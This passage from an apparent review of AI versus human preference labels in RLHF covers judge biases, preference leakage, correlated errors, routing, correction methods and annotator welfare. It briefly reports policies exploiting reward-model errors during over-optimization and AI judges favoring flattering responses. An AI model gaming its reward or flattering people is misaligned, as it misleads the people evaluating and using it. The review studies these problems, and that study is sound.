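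The noise also reproduced over-optimization. As training continues, the policy's reward keeps rising, but people eventually like its responses less because it has started to exploit the reward model's errors. Dubois and colleagues saw this with human labels and with the noisy simulation, but not when GPT-4 with a single prompt both gave the labels and judged the results. A developer relying on that evaluation would probably train for too long. To find the point where quality starts to fall, people need to compare several saved versions of the policy.

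### Human labels and perfect labels in control tasks

In some tasks outside language, labels can be checked against a right answer. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In each comparison, 50 crowd workers watched two clips of the figure and chose the better one, and the majority choice became the label. The synthetic labels came from the formula that defines success in each task, so they were correct by definition. The experiment therefore compares people with an ideal labeler, not a language model.

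The policies received ten rounds of labels during training, with 100 pairs in each. The researchers scored them with the task formula, where 1 is the performance of a policy trained directly on that formula:

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of labels | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round of labels | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
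| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and synthetic labels worked about equally well until late in training, when the synthetic ones worked better. By then the figure was moving nearly as it should, and the researchers think people could no longer guide it towards the remaining improvements. Agreement between the crowd workers had risen from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, so greater agreement did not mean more useful labels.

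In a separate test using only the first round of labels, policies trained on human labels did better on all three tasks than those trained on the formula's labels. For walking, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.69. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people did better because they could call a tie, while the formula always ranked one clip higher, even when the figure flailed equally badly in both. An AI labeler can express the same kind of doubt with soft labels.

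Agreement between the two kinds of label was again a poor guide to the results. In the first round, human and synthetic labels matched least often for running, at 58%, yet the resulting policies were closest on that task, at 1.01 and 0.96.

How much of this applies to chatbots is uncertain. The same formula produced both the synthetic labels and the final scores, which favors the synthetic labels, and no such formula exists for scoring a letter of condolence. But the late decline in the value of human labels could also occur with chatbots. As a chatbot improves, its responses become harder to tell apart, and crowd workers may miss differences that still matter.

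### Comparisons with newer models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 make the same comparison with newer models, and the newest ones leave out either human labels or human judges. In the closest match to Google's experiment, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to label the same OpenAI summaries and a larger set of Anthropic's conversations. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results. These are the win rates against the supervised baseline:

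| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the differences between the models trained on GPT-4o's labels and those trained on the original human labels are within the margin of error. The cleaned human labels gave clearly better results than GPT-4o's on conversations, but a model had changed many of them. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels.

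In the conversation experiments, the baseline had learned to imitate the responses that people preferred in the same dataset, so it already contained information from human preference labels. This may be one reason why further training on the original labels, human or AI, made so little difference.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to correct biased AI labels. For summaries and dialogue, the researchers used a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as a stand-in for human annotators. Their experiment on summaries shows the harm a systematic bias can do. They adjusted a small AI labeler to favor longer summaries, so that it matched the reference labels on only 63% of pairs. They trained one policy on a mixture of labels, 80% from this labeler and the rest from Haiku, and another on Haiku's labels alone.

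With Haiku as the judge, the model trained on the mixture beat the dataset's own summaries 72% of the time, and the model trained on Haiku's labels alone beat them 82% of the time. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, the win rates were 72% and 77%, so the advantage of Haiku's labels fell by about half. A policy tends to score best with the judge whose preferences it was trained on, which could also have helped the model trained on human labels in AlpacaFarm.

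Google's extra-small labeler had about the same agreement rate, 62.7%, but the policy trained on its labels seemed to do only three points worse. Though the two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, they suggest that the kind of error matters as much as the number, because a policy learns to write long responses from labels that consistently favor length and learns very little from errors that cancel out.

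*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) included human annotators in its final judging. In a small blind test, the majority of annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of items and the base policy on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. A majority vote of AI judges favored the trained policy on 63.3% of items. These results support the paper's automated training method, but the test did not include a policy trained on human labels.

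### Which tasks the evidence covers

The language experiments cover summaries of Reddit posts, short conversations and simple instructions, and nearly all use small policies. They offer no direct evidence about long research reports, software agents that work for hours or advice from specialists. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

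The evidence is also limited for companies that build the most capable models. Dubois and colleagues assume that the labeler is much more powerful than the policy, and they point out that this will not be true for a state-of-the-art model. Google's experiments with labelers no larger than the policy are encouraging, but they used the smallest version of PaLM 2 on two simple tasks.

A developer working on a different task can run a small version of Google's experiment. The developer would collect human and AI labels for the same pairs, train one policy on each set of labels from the same baseline, and ask people who didn't label the training data to compare the policies' responses blind. If people really prefer one policy 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 53% of the time, the developer would need about 2,200.

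## Finding the errors that AI labels bring in

Comparing two trained policies can show that one set of labels worked worse, but not why. To find out, a developer has to look for specific errors in the labels. The most damaging are systematic errors, which push many labels in the same direction.

### Why more labels do not remove a bias

Suppose that 60% of people prefer the concise response in a certain kind of pair. A developer could collect labels from people who click at random one time in five, and so choose the concise response 58% of the time. The developer could instead use an AI labeler that favors long responses and chooses the concise one only 45% of the time.

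| | Inattentive people | Biased AI labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of labels for the concise response | 58% | 45% |
| Chance that most of 100 labels favor the long response | About 4% | About 82% |
| Chance that most of 10,000 labels favor the long response | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Collecting more labels averages out random clicks but not the AI labeler's systematic errors, so adding more AI labels makes a wrong result look more certain.

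The two kinds of error also affect the reward model differently. If all the human annotators paid full attention, it would score the concise response 0.41 points, or log(0.60 ÷ 0.40), higher than the long one. Random clicks shrink that lead to 0.32 points. The biased labels reverse it, putting the long response 0.20 points ahead, and the policy then learns to write longer responses.

### A model's preference for its own text

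Language models often choose their own writing when they compare responses. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then judge the summaries in pairs. For every pair of models, the rates at which each chose its own summary over the other's added up to more than 100%. They would have added up to 100% if both models had applied the same standard.

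Models may prefer their own text because they can recognize it. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own text, the models' preference for it rose or fell too. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to prefer whichever summary was labeled with their own name, even when the researchers had swapped the names.

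Much of the self-preference measured in AI judges has another explanation. Several studies had counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was worse. But a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained.

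Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers to everyday instructions an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than it gave to other models' inferior answers. Some larger models still showed a real bias, including Llama 3.3 70B, whose bias was 23.3 points on a multiple-choice exam. On news summaries, GPT-4 favored its own inferior work less than that of others, although GPT-5, rather than people, decided which summaries were inferior.

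*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that self-preference persists in newer judges, with Claude Sonnet as an exception, and that changing only the author's name in a filename could shift a score.

An AI labeler may be favoring its own model family if it chooses that family's responses more often than people do on the same pairs. The risk of this bias is greatest when the two responses in a pair come from different models. A developer can reduce it by taking both responses from the same policy, removing author names and using a labeler from another family. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, asking the judge to reason first helped some models but made others worse.

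### Preference leakage

An AI judge can also favor a model trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

The researchers measured how much better each student did with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose a teacher gives its student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so the teacher's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score averages this excess over the two students being compared. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

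| Relation between the judge and the writer of the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so a developer has to measure it for each pair of models. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned only from preference labels supplied by GPT-4o and Gemini. Replacing annotators with an AI labeler therefore seems to carry less of this risk than training on the AI's own answers.

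The judges could not reliably recognize their students' text, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. Style explains part of the leakage, since the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses in a neutral style. In a separate test against human labels, adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples cut its excess errors in favor of related students from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the judge's instructions did not help. The simplest protection is to have people, or a model unrelated to the labeler, judge the final policy.

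### Length, formatting and flattery

AI labelers can reward the way a response looks or sounds. To separate this from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite responses to add one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In their paper, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature. On average, reward models and chatbots disagreed with the majority choice on 39.4% of pairs.

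A model's strong preference is not always an error, because people may share it. Models preferred responses with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. However, the chatbots chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Human labels may cause some of the reward models' errors. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one response used lists, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn such a tendency as a general rule.

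*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five chatbots on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators. With only 30 pairs, the 73% could be chance, but the 97% is unlikely to be. Preferences about length varied more. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favored padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored concise ones, so a correction designed for one labeler could make another's labels worse.

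Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which the padded or flattering version was labeled as the worse one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test did not drop. A developer can also strip the formatting from both responses before labeling, but then the labels cannot reflect formatting that readers find useful.

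### Answers that someone has to check

A labeler that cannot tell which answer is right may choose the more detailed one. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) found that GPT-3.5's labels matched human labels on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. Choosing at random would match 50%.

The researchers trained a policy on these labels, and annotators judged it on 240 prompts. In 58% of cases, they preferred its response to the original model's. Yet the share of responses they found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy added a long, inaccurate commentary on the poem. The drop in satisfactory responses amounts to only 11 prompts and could be due to chance, but the policy's average score on four automatic benchmarks also fell during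 training, from 47.3 to 39.4.

To fix this, the researchers gave the labeler the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The labeler first sorted the responses into right and wrong, then compared the reasoning of the right ones. Wrong responses counted as tied with each other. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. A policy trained with this method and extra safety data gave satisfactory responses to 65.0% of the prompts.

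GPT-3.5 was poor at mathematics by today's standards, so its accuracy is out of date. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine newer models on 1,000 preference pairs with known winners, and the best chose correctly 95.5% of the time. Newer models can still make mistakes on questions that need specialist knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. When correct answers or test programs exist, a developer should still give them to the labeler.

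### Errors that many models share

Taking the majority vote of several AI labelers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This agreement was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

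Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of labelers and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine labelers count as nine votes if their errors are independent (φ = 0), but as only one if they always fail together (φ = 1). In Kohli's main test, on how pairs of sentences relate, φ was 0.391, so nine models count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as less than 2.6 votes.

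The nine models were worth 2.0 votes on the preference pairs, and their majority was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single model. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three language tasks. That comparison favors people because the majority of 100 annotators defined the right answer, so an error that most people share counted as correct.

Checking whether models agree cannot reveal the errors they share. In Kohli's main test, nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked for contradictions among a model's answers, but this method cannot detect shared errors that are internally consistent.

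The obvious remedies did little. Using one model per company left 1.9 effective votes, weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped, and asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, about six points below the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the panel, such as checked facts or human labels.

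### Preferences that go missing

When people's preferences differ, an AI labeler can erase the minority's preference from the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer a blunt answer and 30% a tactful one. A reward model trained on labels from a representative sample of people should score blunt answers about 0.85 points higher, and the gap stays limited because some of the labels favor tactful answers. If an AI labeler always chooses the blunt answer, training keeps widening the gap. Human labels lose the same information if the developer keeps only the majority choice for each pair.

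The resulting labels may look better because they are more consistent. A pooled test can also hide the loss. Omar and colleagues found that three of the four models that passed with all annotators failed among Latinx annotators. When a model fails for one group, the developer needs more labels from that group.

Researchers have measured this fault less than the others, especially across languages. A labeler that agrees with English-speaking annotators may not reflect what French speakers want. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbot responses in French. The paper warns that a response's length, style and speed can influence the votes, and that some users may not read both responses carefully. Such data can supply missing preferences, but they also need checking.

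### The case against language models as judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers adopted AI judges before establishing what the judges measure. They borrow the social sciences' distinction between reliability, which means that a measurement gives consistent results, and validity, which means that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Random errors harm reliability, while systematic errors harm validity.

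The paper questions four assumptions about language models: that they can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that their use can safely grow, and that they are cost-effective. On the first, it examines how researchers used SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. The original annotators saw five summaries together and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later researchers had models score one summary at a time, sometimes from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one team gave no definition of fluency. A correlation between the human and model scores does not show that they measure the same thing.

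The paper warns that developers increasingly use related models to write, label and test the same data, so the final score may reflect the judge's preferences instead of real improvement. It also argues that the savings leave out the effects on workers. Annotation is many people's main income, and the paper says displacing them "does not resolve the underlying issues", which include very low pay, opaque platforms and a lack of power. It calls for better working conditions and alternatives based on workers' needs, but accepts that AI could spare people from traumatic material.

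One reply is that human labels fail several of the same tests, so rejecting AI labels would not make human labels valid. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves cite a review of 20 years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. SummEval's crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on every criterion, and annotators in other projects favored long answers.

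This reply weakens the case for treating human labels as a gold standard, but it doesn't show that AI labels are reliable. Two flawed sources can agree because they share a bias, and Kohli's results suggest that models share their errors more than people do. The reply also doesn't address the argument about workers, because even perfect AI labels would not improve the pay or conditions of the people they replaced.

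### An audit of AI labels

A team can look for each fault with a few hundred comparisons. It needs human labels from people who did not use chatbots to do the labeling, and before it sees the results, it should decide how large a gap between the AI and human labels it will accept.

| Fault | Sample | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | 200 prompts on which people judged the labeler's own response worse than a third model's, each with another model's response that also lost | The labeler chooses its own losing response more often than the other model's |
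| Preference leakage | 500 prompts answered by the trained policy and a comparison model | The labeler gives the policy a higher win rate than people and an unrelated model do |
| Length, formatting and flattery | 100 pairs per feature with the same content, each judged by three people | The labeler chooses the version with the feature much more often than people do |
| Unchecked answers | 500 pairs with known answers for each type of task | Accuracy is near 50%, or much lower than on other tasks |
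| Shared errors | 200 items with known answers, labeled by every model on the panel | Effective votes are fewer than half the number of models |
| Missing preferences | 300 items per group or language, with at least three labels from that group on each | The labeler passes with all annotators pooled but fails within a group |

Most of these sample sizes come from the studies described above, but the 200 prompts for self-preference are only a starting point. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on each rate is about ten points, so a five-point gap between the labeler and people could easily be due to chance.

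Differences in length between responses can distort tests for other biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) samples 500 human-labeled pairs for each bias. To reduce this distortion, it leaves out pairs in which the rejected response is more than twice as long as the preferred one, except when testing for length bias.

The team should repeat the audit during training, because the policy's responses change as it learns. At each stage, people should also mark whether each response is acceptable on its own. At Tencent, those marks revealed the problem while the win rate was still above 50%.

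## Dividing the labels between people and models

An AI labeler may be reliable on some pairs and poor on others, so a developer may want labels from both people and a model. The simplest approach is to pool the labels, which Lee and colleagues tried for summaries. They trained one reward model on human and AI labels together and another on human labels alone. Raters preferred the policy from the pooled labels to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy from human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and raters liked the two policies about equally in a direct comparison. After the length correction, the figures were 61% and 67%, so there is no sign that adding AI labels helped.

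Pooling human and AI labels treats them as interchangeable. Lee and colleagues suggest other combinations might work better, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels for the new policy's responses. Other researchers give people a specific job, such as labeling the pairs a model handles badly.

### Sending people the pairs where they help most

In routing, the developer predicts which pairs will gain most from a human label and sends only those to people. The prediction has to use something known before labeling, such as the topic or language of the prompt. A developer can proceed as follows:

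1. Draw a random sample of each type of pair and collect an AI label and several human labels for each.
2. Work out how often the AI labeler and a single person match the majority of the other people.
3. Send people the types with the largest gain per dollar until the money runs out.
4. Use AI labels for the rest.

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and 50,000 pairs of three types. A trial produces these (invented) results:

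| Type of request | Pairs | AI labeler matches the majority | One person matches the majority | Gain from using a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 35,000 | 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| Vague requests | 9,000 | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| Questions about local customs | 6,000 | 65% | 85% | +20 points |

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label costs $0.06. The trial uses 200 pairs of each of the three types. Three people label each pair, and their majority choice is the standard for comparing a fourth person with the AI labeler. The trial therefore needs 2,400 human labels, which cost $1,608. AI labels for all 50,000 pairs cost $3,000, and human labels for the 6,000 questions about local customs cost $4,020. This leaves $1,372 of the $10,000 budget.

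| Plan | Pairs labeled | Labels that match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 14,925 | 85.5% |
| AI only | 50,000 | 85.2% |
| AI, with people labeling 8,000 random pairs | 50,000 | 85.3% |
| AI, with people labeling the local questions | 50,000 | 87.6% |

Routing the local questions to people corrects a net 1,200 labels. Sending people 8,000 random pairs corrects a net of only about 26, because most of those pairs are everyday questions, where the AI labeler does better than people.

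The remaining $1,372 would pay for human labels on about 2,000 vague requests, but the 4-point gain in accuracy over the AI labeler could be due to chance. With 200 trial pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 7.5 points. The developer could instead buy two more human labels for each of about 1,000 local questions. If people's mistakes are independent, the majority of three would be right 94% of the time instead of 85%, so about 90 more labels would be correct.

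Skipping the trial and picking the pairs on which a model is least certain can backfire, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Each test combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI labels, so people supplied between 3% and 67% of the new labels. The methods differed in how they chose pairs for the AI judge, so the study did not test how to choose pairs for people to label.

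The researchers measured how far the policy implied by each set of labels was from one based on a larger set of human preferences. A lower figure is better:

| Labels added to the starting model | Distance from the reference policy (× 1,000) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Human labels, and AI labels on the most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
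| Human labels, and AI labels on random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Human labels, and AI labels chosen by the researchers' method | 1.99 | 58.3% |

The researchers' method avoids pairs where a human preference is hard to tell from the judge's bias. Selection matters because biases that cancel out over a whole dataset may not cancel out over part of it. For example, a judge might favor long answers on some topics and short ones on others, and a selection method could pick mostly pairs from topics where the judge favors long ones.

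The practical benefit is less certain. The best method beat random selection by only 0.05 points in accuracy, and the reference policy was an estimate. The methods also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels. The researchers did not count these in the budget, but a developer starting from nothing would have to pay for them.

### Correcting the labels that are probably wrong

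Xu and colleagues let a model label everything first and then use people to correct it. Their method, RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), finds likely mistakes with a reward model:

1. An AI labeler labels a random quarter of the dataset, and the developers train a reward model on its labels.
2. For each pair, the software subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. A large positive difference means that the reward model agrees with the label, and a negative one means that it disagrees.
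3. The software reverses the labels with the most negative differences. People label the pairs just above them, up to 4% of the quarter.
4. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

Each round used human labels for 1% of the full dataset. The researchers chose the reward model that had received human labels for 6% of Anthropic's conversation pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of OpenAI's summary pairs (about 6,500). Its accuracy against the human labels was 89.6% for conversations and 88.0% for summaries, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o's labels alone.

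They then trained policies on the different sets of labels, with these win rates against the supervised baseline:

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting clearly beat AI labels alone. It beat the full set of human labels by about two points on each task, but that is close to the margin of error, and Claude, rather than people, judged the results.

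The human labels were essential. In a separate test that started from a weaker labeler, GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with them raised it to 87.7%. The larger gain also depended on repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI ones. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

However, when the method required a human label, the researchers took it from the cleaned version of the existing dataset instead of asking an annotator. A reward model had already made those labels more consistent, and this cleaning required the full set of human labels. New annotators would probably disagree more, especially on difficult pairs, so the figure of 6% to 7% may be too low for a real project.

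RLTHF can also miss the AI labeler's consistent errors, because it looks for labels that conflict with the labeler's usual pattern. If the labeler consistently favors padded answers, the reward model learns the same preference and its scores match the wrong labels, so people may never see those pairs. When the labeler correctly chooses a concise answer, the software may treat that label as an error and reverse it. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the labels that look most reliable, but this sample is under 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch major misunderstandings.

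### Verifying a small set that guides the rest

In Skywork's project, people's labels served as examples for AI labelers and as a test for the reward model. Liu and colleagues ran the first stage in eight rounds. In each round, they tested the current reward model on the human-verified pairs and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability of 50% or less, the software retrieved eight similar pairs, and if the probability was 75%, it retrieved two. AI labelers then labeled the new pairs.

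In the second stage, the researchers trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair from the much larger public collection if its existing label agreed with this "gold" model and with either the AI labelers or the best reward model from the first stage. About 5 million pairs passed without new labeling.

The first stage contained about a million pairs, so people verified at most about 4% of the 26 million in the final training set. The best reward model trained on that set averaged 85.8 on seven standard tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model.

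Liu and colleagues tested the human contribution separately only in the first round, because testing every version of the full process would have been impractical. Adding pairs that AI labelers filtered on their own raised the average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people filtered raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI labelers similar human-verified examples improved on unguided AI labeling by 0.9 points.

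How people worked also made a large difference:

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| A description of the task and a written guideline as well | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, including search engines and chatbots | 3.2 points |

The same annotators labeled a different set of pairs under each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had scored within 0.6 points of each other, so differences between the sets do not explain the 3.2-point gain. For a small seed set, careful checking may therefore help more than adding quick comparisons.

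### Correcting the bias with a human sample

Instead of fixing individual labels, a developer can measure the AI labeler's average bias and subtract it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, part of a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = AI average − (AI average on the human sample − human average on the same sample)

Suppose an AI labeler chooses the longer response in 62% of 10,000 pairs. People and the AI labeler also both label a random sample of 400 comparable pairs, in which the AI labeler chooses the longer response 63% of the time and people choose it 52% of the time. Subtracting this 11-point bias from 62% gives a corrected average of 51%. Adding the 400 human labels to the 10,000 AI labels would only have lowered the average to 61.6%.

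Removing the bias does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. If the AI labeler and people disagree on 25% of the pairs in this example, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 4.9 points, the same as using the 400 human labels alone. If they disagree on only 15%, the margin falls to 3.8 points, which would otherwise require about 680 human labels. AI labelers often disagree with people on a quarter of preference pairs or more, so their labels may add little precision. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement that adjusts how much weight the AI labels get. It also cites many studies that use such corrections to evaluate models.

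Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training with DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labeled pairs − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the human-labeled pairs

If the AI labeler favors long responses, a policy that also favors them has a low loss on the AI labels. On the human-labeled pairs, the policy's loss is lower with the AI labels than with the human ones, so the AI-label loss minus the human-label loss is negative. Subtracting this difference raises the policy's overall loss, so the policy no longer gains from copying the bias.

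The correction works only if the human sample represents the AI-labeled pairs. When different models wrote the two sets of responses, Xia and colleagues give more weight to human-labeled pairs that resemble the AI-labeled ones. A developer can't simply use the pairs that RLTHF sends to people as this sample, because the AI labeler's error rate on those pairs is unusually high.

In the experiments, the corrected methods beat simple mixtures of biased and clean labels and came close to training on clean labels alone. Where human labels were unavailable, the experiments used labels from a model instead. The results therefore support the mathematics but don't establish how well the method works with inconsistent human annotators.

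### Taking labels from ordinary users

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted from their prompts, but many click carelessly. The company cannot add test questions to catch them because users choose the prompts. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one better than the other, and estimating each user's attentiveness from how often they choose the better model's answer.

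For example, suppose people who read carefully prefer model A's answer 74% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, a user who always reads carefully should choose model A about 37 times. A user who reads carefully only a fifth of the time and otherwise picks at random should choose it about 27 times. The developer then drops the least attentive users. This needs only perhaps a few dozen paid labels, to estimate how often model A's answer is better.

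Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. In four main tests, training a policy on labels from only the most attentive 80% of users, rather than from everyone, raised its win rate against the untrained model by 1 to 6 points. Filtering out the less attentive users did not help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users chose each side equally often.

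The users were simulated, with a reward model making the attentive choices and random clicks standing in for careless ones, so they differed in attention but not in taste. A real user who carefully reads both answers but prefers the weaker model's shorter style would look careless, and the filter could remove their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when preferences differ.

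### High-stakes, specialist and contested judgments

In medicine, law and employment, where Lee and colleagues treat trained human experts as the gold standard, the safest choice is to have experts label every pair. An AI labeler can label the same pairs, and another expert can review any disagreement. Routing and targeted correction are riskier because they leave most AI labels unchecked, and those could include a confident error about a drug dose. If experts cannot label everything, they should also check a random sample of the pairs that the software classifies as easy.

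Specialist work with less serious consequences suits a seed set because a few experts can take the time to verify carefully, but the developer has to choose those experts deliberately. In *DSArena* (2026), three AI judges each matched users' votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons between data analyses. The judges gave more weight to statistical justification, while users cared more about visual clarity and presentation. Replacing users with AI judges also changed the ranking of the systems. The agreement rate does not show whether users or judges chose the sounder analysis, so a developer who wants sound statistics needs labels from statisticians.

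On contested questions, such as how blunt a chatbot should be about religion, the developer needs several labels per pair from each affected group and should preserve the disagreement between them. Targeted correction works poorly here because it treats a label that conflicts with the general pattern as a likely mistake. Some of the human labels that Xu and colleagues reversed when cleaning the data were probably sincere minority preferences. A statistical correction can work if the developer calculates it separately for each group, but a single correction for everyone would only move the labels towards the average person's view.

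### What the remaining annotators do

In mass comparison, annotators get a mix of easy and difficult pairs. With RLTHF, they mostly get pairs that a reward model can't rank reliably. These are likely to take longer, so a worker paid the same amount per label would earn less per hour. The work also comes in bursts. For the conversation data, annotators would provide about 1,600 labels each round, then wait while the developers trained a new reward model.

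Verifying a seed set is closer to editing and fact-checking, since Skywork's annotators had to correct guidelines and look up facts before deciding.

For a statistical correction, annotators label ordinary pairs, but they must do it without a chatbot's help. If a third of them secretly copied the AI labeler in the earlier example, the measured bias would fall from 11 points to about 7, and the developer would correct too little. Routing also depends on independent human labels in the trial.

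When users supply the labels, the developer may need to pay only the few annotators who estimate how often one model is better. Users make the comparisons for free, usually without training or detailed criteria, although Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with credit points or badges.

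## Working out what the switch saves and what workers lose

When a buyer replaces human comparisons with a model's, the amount the buyer saves differs from the amount workers lose. Google's experiment with Reddit summaries is a useful example because Lee and colleagues estimated a price for both kinds of label. At $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label, 92,000 comparisons cost about $5,500 with AI or $61,600 with people. The experiment took no work from anybody because the human labels already existed, so the calculation below is for a hypothetical buyer who needs a dataset of this size and would otherwise pay people to label all of it.

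### The price of an AI label

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's price from September 2023, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the explanation 61, and the labeler ran once for each order of the summaries:

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

This leaves out the second call that each order needed. Counting it would have raised the price to about $0.11, but a current model can explain and choose in one call.

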